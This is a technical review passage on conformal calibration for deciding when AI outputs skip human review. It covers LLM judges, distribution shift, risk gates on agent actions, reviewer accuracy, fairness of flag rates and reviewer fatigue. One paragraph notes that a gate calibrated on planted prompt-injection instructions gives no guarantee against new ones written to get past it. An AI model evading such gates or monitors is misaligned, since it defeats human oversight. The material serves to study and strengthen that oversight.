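Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) studies when to accept a judge's choice between two answers without asking a person. A choice is correct if it matches the one most human annotators prefer, and the system accepts it if the judge's confidence is at least λ. The goal is for the judge to disagree with the human majority in at most a share α of accepted comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The method uses no prediction sets, but it addresses the same problem of limiting errors among accepted cases.

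For each candidate λ, they count the accepted calibration comparisons, n, and the disagreements among them, k. They then compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate:

the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

If 10 of 200 accepted comparisons are disagreements, the observed disagreement rate is 5%. At δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the true rate is about 7.6%, because if the true rate were 7.6%, a sample of 200 would contain 10 or fewer disagreements one time in ten. At δ = 0.05, the bound is about 8.3%. Both bounds meet a 10% limit but not a 5% one. Meeting a 5% limit at δ = 0.1 would require five or fewer disagreements in 200.

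The search for λ, called fixed-sequence testing, starts at the strictest value and moves down until the bound first exceeds α. The table shows a hypothetical search with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1.

| λ | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 5.2% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 7.6% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 10.4% |

The search stops at 0.85 and uses 0.90, although the observed rate at 0.85 is still below 10%.

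Because the cut-offs are tested in a fixed order, δ does not have to be stricter at each one, as it normally would when every test is another chance for an unsafe cut-off to pass by luck. A cut-off is unsafe if its true disagreement rate is above α. The search can end at an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations in which people compared two chatbots' answers. They drew 500 comparisons for calibration, repeated this 1,000 times, and counted how often agreement on the accepted comparisons among the rest reached 85%.

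| Rule | Accepted | Runs that reached 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 choice | 100% | 0% |
| Accept if GPT-4's confidence is at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Lowest cut-off with observed disagreement below 15%, GPT-4 | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Upper bound, three judges in turn | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Choosing the cut-off by the observed rate alone fails almost half the time, as expected without a safety margin. In the last row, a small model judges first and passes comparisons to stronger models when its confidence is too low. Each of the three judges has its own cut-off, calibrated at δ/3 on the comparisons that the earlier judges left undecided. In an oversight scheme, people would review the comparisons that the last judge leaves undecided.

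The judges are now several generations old. The statistical argument holds for any model, but the share of comparisons that the system can accept depends on which model is used. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4's own probabilities were badly overconfident. They got better estimates by prompting the model several times, each time with a different set of examples of human preferences, and averaging the results.

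The comparisons that the system left undecided were also harder for people to judge. In a separate annotation of 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on the undecided comparisons, compared with 90% on the accepted ones.

### Choosing among many answers

A judge's confidence is a poorer guide to its agreement with people when there are more than two answers to choose from. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this with a ranking loss in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*. They set 20 confidence cut-offs and computed the judge's agreement with people on the cases above each one. The ranking loss is the share of pairs of cut-offs in which the stricter one has the lower agreement, so 0 means that confidence orders risk perfectly and about 0.5 means that the order is random.

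Their remedy has two stages. The first uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist. The nonconformity score is the rank the judge gives the answer people prefer, and the threshold is a number k, such as 3, so the shortlist is the judge's top k answers. This shortlist contains the preferred answer with probability at least 1 − α. In the second stage, the system accepts the judge's choice if its lead over the rest of the shortlist meets a margin set by fixed-sequence testing.

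The table gives the ranking loss for the model Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts.

| Candidate summaries | Choosing one directly | First stage: shortlist contains the preferred one | Second stage: choosing from the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With ten candidates and a target of 81% agreement, the two-stage method accepted 64% of cases, and the judge agreed with people on 88% of them. The single-stage method with the same kind of confidence score accepted 50%, with 83% agreement.

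Li and colleagues also report that the single-stage method missed its target far too often, which they attribute to poor ordering. But the fixed-sequence argument doesn't require confidence to order risk correctly. Poor ordering should make the search stop early and accept fewer cases, without breaking the guarantee. Some of their figures also conflict. For Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, one single-stage version averaged 74% agreement, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across random splits of the data. With that mean and standard deviation, at most about 13% of splits could exceed 81% under any distribution, yet the paper reports 47.6%. The evidence that shortlisting improves the ordering is therefore more convincing than the evidence that it restores a failed guarantee.

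The two-stage guarantee has a gap of its own. The second stage limits errors to ε among accepted cases whose shortlist contains the preferred answer, but for a new case nobody knows whether it does. Li and colleagues combine the stages into

P(judge agrees with people | case accepted) ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − α),

which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% in their tests. This requires the shortlist to contain the preferred answer at least as often in accepted cases as in all cases. They support the assumption with measurements, but conformal prediction doesn't guarantee it, because shortlist coverage is an average over all cases. If the assumption failed completely, all the missed answers, 10% of cases, could fall among the 64% that the system accepts. The shortlist would then miss 15.6% of the time in accepted cases, and the guaranteed agreement would drop from 81% to 76%.

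### Small groups among the accepted cases

All these guarantees are still averages, though now over accepted cases. Suppose the 200 accepted comparisons with 10 disagreements cover two topics.

| Topic | Accepted | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 190 | 2 | 1% |
| Drug doses | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| All | 200 | 10 | 5% |

The upper bound is 7.6% however the disagreements are distributed, so the judge passes a 10% limit. If new comparisons follow the same pattern, about 500 of every 10,000 choices that the system accepts concern drug doses, and about 400 of those are wrong. A stricter cut-off may not help because, as Jones and colleagues showed for confidence cut-offs, a group that the model mostly gets wrong can have an even higher error rate among the cases that remain.

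A designer who suspects a problem with drug doses can calibrate a separate cut-off for them. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this requires at least 22 accepted calibration comparisons about doses with no disagreements, because 0.9²² is just below 0.1. If doses make up 5% of accepted comparisons, the calibration set needs about 440 accepted comparisons to include 22 about doses.

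## What happens when new cases differ from the calibration data?

The guarantees so far assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A hospital that calibrates in January and keeps its threshold until December relies on this assumption, which can fail in three ways. The mix of cases can change, for example when the hospital takes over a clinic for previously treated patients. The relation between inputs and answers can change, as when pathologists adopt new grading rules and the same image gets a different label. Finally, the right answer may not be among the model's candidates, as when a patient has a tumour type that isn't on its list.

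A change of mix lowers overall coverage by itself if the groups had unequal coverage to begin with. Here is an invented example.

| | Coverage in group | Share of cases in January | Share in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Previously treated | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Overall coverage | | 90% | 82.5% |

The model performs exactly as well on each group of patients in December as it did in January. If the hospital had calibrated separately for the two groups, each would have had 90% coverage, and so would any mix of them.

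### Reweighting the calibration cases

Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for a change of mix without new labels. Each case x gets a weight called the density ratio:

w(x) = (how common x is among new cases) / (how common x is among calibration cases).

In the example, routine patients get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and previously treated patients get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold then comes from the same weighted sum as in Guan's local method, with the new case's own weight on an infinite score. The threshold might rise until coverage is 98% for routine patients and 82% for previously treated patients. Weighting would then restore average coverage to 90% in the new mix, but leave a 16-point gap between the groups.

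The method assumes that answers depend on inputs in the same way as before, that every kind of new case also occurs in the population behind the calibration data (otherwise its weight is infinite), and that the weights are known. In practice, developers estimate the weights from unlabelled cases, and coverage can fall by up to half the average error in the weights, according to a bound cited in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026).

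Unequal weights also make the threshold noisier, because a few heavily weighted cases have a large effect on it. Pournaderi gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population but about 1% of new cases, so its weight is about 21. Worst-case bounds treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller, but Pournaderi proves that at α = 0.05 the main factor is only about 5, the average weight among the 5% of new cases with the largest weights. This smaller factor improves the bound on overall coverage but doesn't help the subgroup. A calibration set of 1,000 cases would contain no members of the subgroup about 61% of the time, and weighting can't replace their missing scores.

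Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, bound the coverage gap without estimating density ratios. Any shift affects coverage only through the scores of the correct labels. Those scores are unknown for unlabelled cases, but each must lie between the lowest and highest scores of the candidate labels. This range gives an upper bound on the coverage gap, averaged over all values of α, and their method chooses weights that make the bound small. The bound can be loose, and they acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage under every shift.

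### Language-model judges with uncertain group shares

A developer who uses a language model as a judge may find that the cases it receives have shifted from simple questions towards code. The density ratio is then each group's share of the new cases divided by its share of the calibration data, but the developer can only estimate those shares from samples. In *CS-WCP*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) account for this uncertainty in the prediction set.

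Suppose samples show that code made up between 15% and 25% of the old traffic and makes up between 40% and 50% of the new. The weight for code is then somewhere between 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 and 0.50/0.15 = 3.3. CS-WCP includes a label if any combination of weights within such ranges would include it. Coverage is at least

1 − α − δ − τ − κ,

where δ is the allowed chance that some range misses the true share, τ measures how much the cases have changed within groups, and κ measures how much the answers have changed for the same inputs. The developer chooses δ, but unlabelled data can't put an upper limit on τ or κ.

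Shihab and Afrin tested the method with two labels, correct and incorrect, at α = 0.1. They built 336 shifts by changing the mix of known groups and took another 336 from moves between tasks. The last column is calculated from the two-label equation, assuming that almost no prediction sets are empty.

| Shifts and method | Average coverage | Shifts with coverage below 90% | Labels per set | Error among singletons |
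|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed, ordinary | 95.4% | 44 | 1.65 | 13% |
| Constructed, CS-WCP | 97.3% | 13 | 1.74 | 11% |
| Between tasks, ordinary | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 | 30% |
| Between tasks, CS-WCP | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 | 29% |

Between tasks, CS-WCP cut missed errors by about two-thirds, mainly because it accepted only a third as many cases. Those it did accept were about as unreliable as before. A method that ignored the data and returned both labels 96.2% of the time, and an empty set otherwise, would average 1.92 labels, so an average of 1.87 is only a small improvement. On the constructed shifts, ordinary conformal prediction at α = 0.075 did nearly as well as CS-WCP, with 16 shifts below 90% and the same average set size. Shihab and Afrin report this, and claim only that their method's caution comes from a stated uncertainty instead of a hand-picked α.

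### From photographs to sketches

Weighting aims at overall coverage, which can look acceptable even when some classes get no protection. Sharma and Dutta (2026) audited three families of vision-language models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP) in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*. These zero-shot models classify images by comparing them with text descriptions, without training on the labelled task. They computed thresholds from ordinary ImageNet photographs at α = 0.1, using the cumulative-probability score, and applied them to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches for each of the same 1,000 classes.

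Overall coverage on the sketches was about 86% for all three models, but the worst class had zero coverage, and 10–12% of classes were below 70%. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, because with 50 images per class and true coverage of 90% everywhere, essentially no class would fall below 70%. The 41–44% of classes below 90% are weaker evidence, since chance alone would put about 38% there. Larger models classified the sketches more accurately, but the share of classes below 70% stayed between 10% and 13%.

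The table shows what the available repairs did for CLIP. Conf-OT is a method that realigns the scores using unlabelled sketches.

| Calibration | Overall coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold, photographs | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One threshold per class, photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Conf-OT, photographs and unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| One threshold per class, labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

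Only labelled sketches helped the worst class. Sharma and Dutta describe its 75% coverage as still below target, but the lowest of 1,000 measured class coverages would typically be about 74% even if every class's true coverage were 90%.

A developer couldn't have identified the failing classes beforehand. A class's coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the model's accuracy on sketches of that class, but at most 0.19 with any measure taken on photographs.

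The results for oversight are better than the zero alone implies. CLIP's average set grew from 11.5 labels on photographs to 26.7 on sketches, so the flags did respond to the change. Singletons, the one-label sets that would skip review, made up 18–41% of the sketches, and their coverage was 89% for CLIP and above 90% for the other two models. Coverage was lowest in sets of more than 100 labels, which a person would review. However, the audit doesn't report how many sketches from the worst classes ended up in singletons and would therefore skip review.

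### Why unlabelled cases are not enough

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove that chance alone does not explain why label-free repairs fail. Their argument compares two worlds, as does the proof that no method can cover every case, but in their argument the troublesome cases can be common.

Suppose a hospital starts receiving biopsies from a new laboratory, and half the images are pale. The model gives "high-grade cancer" a very low probability on these pale images. There are two possible cases: either none of them shows high-grade cancer, or half of all high-grade cancers are spread at random among them. The images and the hospital's old labelled data are the same in both cases, so a method can't tell which is true. To cover 90% of high-grade cancers in the second case, it must include "high-grade"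 in at least 80% of the prediction sets for pale images, even if it covers every other high-grade cancer. It must then do the same in the first case, where that label is always wrong for pale images. Collecting more unlabelled images would not help tell the two cases apart.

The result applies when the shift is unrestricted. If only class frequencies change and cases within each class look the same as before, class-conditional thresholds from the old data remain valid. Real shifts fall between these two cases, as Han and colleagues found when they compared a shared threshold with one per class, both computed from old data at a 90% target.

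| Shift | Overall coverage: shared → per class | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed actions, new people | 88% → 88% | 70% → 77% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Clip art to photographs | 98% → 97% | 19% → 86% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 97% → 95% | 46% → 62% | 4.9 → 13.9 |
| Filmed actions, different dataset | 50% → 49% | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 0.8 |

The old class thresholds worked well for the second shift but were useless for the last. In the third, coverage improved for the worst class, but average coverage in the worst tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%. The thresholds did not indicate which outcome to expect. In the last row, an average of 0.7 labels per set means that more than a quarter of the sets were empty, so sending empty sets to a person would at least have revealed the problem.

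The remedy is to label some new cases from every class. Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least ln(δ/2K) / ln(1 − α) labelled cases per class to produce finite thresholds that are valid for all K classes at once with probability 1 − δ. With three biopsy labels, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 46 per class. If high-grade cancer makes up 2% of biopsies, the hospital would have to label about 2,300 new biopsies to find 46 high-grade cases. Ordinary Mondrian calibration needs only nine cases per class, but it lacks the joint guarantee and can do worse than calibration on old data when new labels are scarce. On the filmed actions with new people, it began to outperform the old class thresholds only at about 42 labels per class.

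### When the right answer is not on the list

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) points out that standard methods assume a known, finite list of labels. If 4% of new biopsies are a tumour type that isn't on the list, none of their prediction sets can contain the correct label, and no choice of α can raise overall coverage above 96%. These biopsies skip review whenever the model confidently picks a listed label. Adding an option such as "not listed here", as Ren and colleagues did for their robots, allows the sets to include a correct answer, but the option's threshold means little unless the calibration set includes cases where that option was correct.

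Adding candidate labels after calibration can also reduce coverage. Sharma and Dutta calibrated on 250 classes and then added 750 wrong candidates. When the score was one minus the probability, coverage fell from 90% to about 79% because the new candidates took probability away from the right label. With the cumulative score, coverage fell by at most 3.7 points. The test always included the right label among the candidates, so it doesn't measure what happens when that label is missing.

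### Unfamiliar tissue and scanners

The prostate study by Olsson and colleagues is an early example of a system that flagged most unfamiliar cases. It flagged 22% of the 794 ordinary biopsies and 80% of the 179 with rare tissue, such as benign growths that resemble cancer and unusual cancers. Among the rare biopsies, three errors went unflagged, compared with 44 if the system had always accepted the model's best guess.

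The conformal guarantee failed on these biopsies of rare tissue. The prediction sets omitted the correct diagnosis for 1.7% of them, against a nominal error rate (α) of 0.1%. Of the 36 answers accepted without review, three were wrong (8%, compared with 0.16% for ordinary biopsies). Two were normal glands classified as cancer, and one was a cancer classified as benign. The flags caught most of the rare tissue only because the model's predictions for it happened to be uncertain.

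Olsson and colleagues trained the model on images from one manufacturer's scanner and tested it on 449 slides from another's. At every level of α, the prediction sets missed the right label more often than α allowed. A statistical test comparing predictions on the calibration and new biopsies could detect the difference with 49 biopsies. For two outside laboratories that also used different scanners, 10 and 12 were enough. A hospital can run such a test on its first batch from a new source before letting any of those biopsies skip review.

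### Errors add up over an agent's actions

For an AI agent, cases can differ from one another within a single task. If a travel-booking agent picks the wrong date at its third action, the hotel, the car and the confirmation email will all follow from that mistake. Each action depends on the situation earlier actions created, so the actions aren't exchangeable. A gate that blocks or corrects an action also changes what the agent sees next, which makes later actions differ from those in the calibration logs.

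Even when the limit on missed errors per action holds, a long task can still be likely to contain one. If 1% of actions are missed errors, the kind of budget *CORA* sets, and errors are independent, a 50-action task has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one. Keeping that chance below 1% by limiting each action separately would take a budget of about 0.02% per action, which requires at least 4,999 labelled actions.

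Independence is only a reference point. The share of runs containing an error could be as low as 1%, if the errors all fall in the same few runs, or as high as 50%, if no run contains more than one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps that each succeed half the time, depending on a coin flip. Multiplying their probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But the true chance is 50% if both succeed on heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. Each step can be perfectly calibrated in all three cases. When Lin and colleagues measured the dependence on chains of questions, they found a positive correlation between errors in only one of four conditions, and it was small.

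### Calibrating on whole runs

The usual approach is to treat each complete run as one case. Actions within a run can then depend on each other in any way, and only the runs need to be exchangeable. For prediction sets, this means recording the worst score in each run, as Ren and colleagues did for robot plans. *ENCP* (2026) does the same for agents that navigate by camera and written instructions, and its sets contain the right action at every step of a run with probability at least 1 − α. This method makes the sets larger. If steps were independent, 90% coverage of a whole 50-step run would require about 99.8% coverage at each step.

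For gates based on a risk score, Yu and colleagues replay logged runs. For each possible cut-off, they follow a run until the first action whose score exceeds it, and count a loss of 1 if harm has already occurred. They then choose the cut-off with the usual conformal risk control rule, applied to runs instead of actions. A 1% limit requires at least 99 labelled runs, and means that at most 1% of new runs are expected to involve harm before the gate stops them.

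The score must reflect enough of the run, because the same email may be harmless or a leak depending on what the agent read earlier. Suppose 20% of runs would end in a leak, and the gate scores leaks and harmless emails alike. To keep leaks to 5% of runs, it can let through only a quarter of the leaks, so it must also stop three-quarters of the harmless emails. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) raise a similar objection to checking only the final answer, which can look fine even when the agent relied on the wrong document. They combine the risk scores of all steps into 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…, so three steps with scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 give the run a score of 0.40. Their guarantee limits only the share of all runs that are both faulty and accepted, so the share of faulty runs among the accepted ones can still be well above α.

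Replaying logs to test different cut-offs works only if the gate does nothing until it stops the run. If the gate brings in a person to help and then lets the agent continue, changing the cut-off changes the agent's later actions. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) therefore rerun every calibration task at every candidate cut-off for a robot that either acts or asks an expert. They count the failed tasks and keep a cut-off only if so few failures would be unlikely with a true failure rate at the maximum tolerable level. With 20 cut-offs, 100 tasks, a 10% limit and 90% confidence across all the cut-offs, a cut-off passes with at most two failures. Rerunning every task this way is practical in a simulator, but much less so with real patients or customers.

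Whole runs can also stop being exchangeable. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists three ways this happens: the calibration tasks come from a hand-picked benchmark, the developer updates the agent, or someone chooses the new queries after seeing the calibration data. The last is a particular problem for security. Yu and colleagues' runs contained planted instructions from a public benchmark. A gate that keeps harm from those instructions within 5% has no guarantee against an attacker who writes new ones to get past it.

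## Does human review correct the errors it is sent?

Limits on missed errors stop at the flag. They count a case as safe once it reaches a person, but people get cases wrong too. For a whole scheme,

total error = P(accepted and wrong) + P(flagged and the reviewer is wrong).

Conformal methods can limit the first term but not the second. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 cases, the model's top label is wrong for 150 of them, and the reviewer gets 10% of flagged cases wrong.

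| Flagged | Missed errors | Reviewer's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 200 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 700 | 15 | 70 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Going from 400 flags to 700 removes 25 missed errors but adds 30 reviewer errors. The model was wrong on only 8% of those 300 extra cases, a lower error rate than the reviewer's. An extra flag lowers total error only if the model is more likely than the reviewer to get that case wrong. Conformal calibration uses no data about the reviewer, so it can't determine when extra flags stop lowering total error.

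### Prediction sets as advice

A reviewer can use the prediction set of a flagged case as a shortlist. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024) ran a randomized trial with 450 paid members of the public to test whether this helps. Each person did one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence. They got no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set. The top-three and conformal sets had about the same coverage, and participants knew what that coverage was.

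Accuracy was highest with conformal sets on all three tasks. It was 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations of individual accuracy higher than with no help, and 0.4 to 0.7 higher than with the top three answers. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

The results are less encouraging for human review, because people given conformal sets beat the model only at recognising objects. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the model's top answer alone, so sending them every comment would have raised the total error rate from 33% to 41%. They were also less accurate than the model at classifying names.

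The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, but a review scheme doesn't send those cases to a reviewer. Cases where the model was less certain, and so gave larger sets, were also harder for people who saw no set. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases would therefore get harder cases and less useful sets than these participants did.

The model's mistakes also carried over to people. Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as its stated coverage implied they should (92% of the time on the emotion task). That is reasonable on average, but anyone who picks from a set that omits the right answer will be wrong. For objects the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries, people with sets tended to do worse than people without them. An under-covered class can therefore add to both terms of the total, through wrong singletons that nobody reviews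 and through larger sets that mislead the reviewer.

Specialists might do better, but they don't always agree on the right answer. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) asked cytology experts with at least 16 years' experience to label small areas of cervical smears. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's prediction sets exactly matched the experts' collected labels for only about a third of the images. Hagos and colleagues excluded the 17% of images to which no two experts had given the same label. A system in real use would also receive images like these, and it is unclear what would count as a reviewer's error on them.

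### Equal coverage can mean unequal help

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, ran a second trial to see whether separate thresholds for groups make people's decisions fairer. They recruited 600 people, who gave 30,000 answers on three tasks:

- **FACET:** naming someone's occupation from a photograph, with groups by apparent age.
- **BiosBias:** naming someone's occupation from a short biography, with groups by gender.
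- **RAVDESS:** naming the emotion in a recorded voice, with groups by gender.

On each task, 50 people got no help, 50 got prediction sets with a shared threshold, 50 got sets with one threshold per group, and 50 got sets from a non-conformal method. All sets had a target coverage of 90%.

For each group, the researchers divided the odds of a right answer with sets by the odds without them. The disparity in the table is the highest of these ratios divided by the lowest, so 1 means that every group benefited equally. Each arrow points from the disparity under a shared threshold to the disparity under separate thresholds.

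| Task | Gap in coverage (points) | Gap in labels per set | Disparity in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| BiosBias | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| RAVDESS | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

On every task, using a separate threshold for each group made coverage more equal but the benefit to people less equal. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size, because raising coverage in a hard group means adding labels to its sets, and larger sets help people less. In FACET, the odds of a right answer about older people were 8% higher than with no help under the shared threshold and 9% lower under separate thresholds, although neither difference was statistically significant.

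No single task is strong evidence. If the BiosBias answers split evenly between men and women, there were about 1,250 per group in each condition, and chance could move one of these ratios by roughly 25% either way. The BiosBias disparity also changed direction, with the shared threshold helping more on men's biographies and separate thresholds helping more on women's. The main evidence is that all three tasks point the same way.

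Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing either average set size or the frequency of singleton sets across groups, rather than coverage. If a scheme flags everything except singletons, equal singleton frequency means equal flag rates.

This advice doesn't transfer directly to review schemes. In the trial, a person decided every case, so a larger set only made the advice worse. In a review scheme, a larger set also sends the case to a person who would not otherwise have seen it. In the heart-disease study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, separate thresholds flagged about 126 more people per 1,000 in the oldest group and reduced missed errors by about 83. Even a reviewer who got half of those extra cases wrong would have lowered the group's total error. Equalizing flag rates could have prevented this extra review.

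*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the trials, repeated the comparison with language models in place of people. Separate thresholds again gave the larger disparity on all three tasks, but the increases differed in size from those with people. On RAVDESS, the disparity rose from 1.11 to 1.79 with language models, compared with 1.01 to 1.28 with people. On BiosBias, it rose only from 1.07 to 1.08 with language models.

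Liu and colleagues then compared five calibration methods on four datasets. Within each dataset, methods with smaller gaps in set size tended to have smaller disparities, and methods with smaller gaps in coverage tended to have larger ones. Each trend is based on five data points. They favour Ding and colleagues' approach of clustering labels of similar difficulty, because it doesn't use group membership and gave a good balance of accuracy and fairness. They present the language models as a cheap first screen for choosing which methods to test on people.

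### Equal coverage against equal flag rates

*On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that groups can't in general have both equal coverage and equal average set size. Suppose one group needs a higher threshold than another to reach 90% coverage, and already has larger sets at the other group's threshold. Raising its threshold can't make its sets smaller, so the gap in size remains. Setting both groups to an average set size between the two would close the gap, but would put one group above 90% coverage and the other below it.

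The conflict can be very small. On FACET, switching from a shared threshold to separate ones to equalize coverage typically changed a group's average set size by about 0.17 labels. On biographies like those in the trial, but with a different classifier and score, the change was about 0.005 labels because nearly every set had one label.

Tasar (2025), in *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off*, states a related theorem about flags. It says that equal coverage and equal flag rates can't both hold if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of positive cases. The theorem covers two-label problems with thresholds on a score that falls as a label's probability rises. It also assumes that the model's uncertainty is comparable across groups, which Tasar checks by comparing how often each predicted probability occurs in each group. The argument has three steps:

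1. Equal coverage requires a separate threshold for each group.
2. A group with a lower base rate, or with harder cases, needs a higher threshold.
3. A higher threshold produces more two-label sets, and so more flags.

The second step wrongly equates low base rates with hard cases. Here are two hypothetical groups for which the model's probabilities are exactly right.

| | 60% of cases | 40% of cases | Share with cancer |
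|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | "benign" at 0.90 | "cancer" at 0.60 | 30% |
| Group B | "cancer" at 0.90 | "benign" at 0.60 | 70% |

With one minus the probability as the score and α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.60 for both groups, so the prediction set includes a label only if its probability is at least 0.40. In each group, the 40% of cases with the less certain prediction get both labels and a flag. Coverage is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 94% in each group. Coverage and flag rates are therefore equal across the groups, even though their base rates are far apart. A strict enough version of the comparability assumption would exclude this example, but then different base rates alone wouldn't cause the conflict.

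The earlier equation for two labels implies that, if no sets are empty, two groups with equal coverage and equal flag rates must also have equal error among their accepted cases, unless every case is flagged. The conflict therefore arises when the model's confident answers are less reliable in one group than in the other. Gao and colleagues also attribute their conflict to differences in the groups' score distributions, not to base rates.

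Tasar's experiments show that flag rates usually diverge between groups in practice. They used 100 random seeds and six datasets on credit, income, reoffending and marketing, and separate thresholds widened the gap in flag rates on every one of the datasets. On a German credit dataset, separate thresholds flagged 39% of one group and 14% of the other.

On these data, separate calibration made review much less equal and coverage only slightly more equal. The paper reports that the average coverage gap fell from 3.2 to 2.3 points while the average gap in flag rates rose from 5.2 to 12.5 points. But averaging its figures for the individual datasets gives a fall from 2.4 to 2.2 points for coverage and a rise from 4.0 to 10.8 points for flag rates. The coverage gap grew on three of the six datasets.

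### Who bears the cost of review

Tasar leaves open whether a higher flag rate protects a group or burdens it. An hour of a pathologist's time burdens a patient little and may catch a cancer, but a loan applicant whose offer expires during a manual check is harmed even if the final decision is right.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines the burden of manual review under UK discrimination law, using hypothetical cases about credit and reoffending. In the credit case, applicants from groups with thin or incomplete credit records tend to get more uncertain predictions. They would face manual review more often, wait longer, and depend more on which loan officer they got. Two people with similar finances could go through different processes because the model had less data on one person's group.

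Sargeant and colleagues compare hiding uncertain predictions from the officer with showing them alongside a warning. They argue that both risk unlawful discrimination, but that a warning is easier to defend under the Equality Act 2010 because the officer keeps the information. They leave open whether warnings lead to better decisions.

The quality of review can also differ between groups. In one of Tasar's simulations, reviewers were right 85% of the time for one group and 95% for the other, and the extra flags from separate thresholds widened the gap in final accuracy by up to 2.2 times. The simulated reviewers had a fixed accuracy that didn't depend on the case or its prediction set, and Liu and colleagues object that such a test ignores how people use the sets. Still, the simulation is a reason to compare each group's total error and waiting time before deciding that its flag rate is too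 high or too low.

### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer's error rate can also depend on how many flags arrive. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for a person who approves the actions of a coding agent. Turan labelled 125 test actions by hand, 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model gives each action a risk score, and the system flags actions that score above a cut-off.

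The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. The table shows the safest flag rate for three capacities.

| Capacity C | Safest flag rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
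| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If too few actions are flagged, dangerous ones run without review, but if too many are flagged, harmless ones use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. When Turan instead assumed a perfect reviewer and penalized missed dangerous actions much more heavily than false alarms, the policy with the lowest penalty was to flag almost everything.

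Turan modeled human reviewers rather than studying them, and assumed the fatigue curve without fitting it to real reviewers, so the safest rates of 64% and 72% shouldn't guide a real system. Many dangerous actions got through even at the best setting, partly because Turan deliberately included many hard cases.

The peak also depends on the order of the queue. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, extra flags would go to the end and wouldn't tire the reviewer before the more dangerous cases. In this model, flagging everything would then be safest again. A hospital can sort a day's biopsies this way, but an agent's actions arrive one at a time, and each may have to wait for the reviewer's answer.

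### When the model decides whether to escalate

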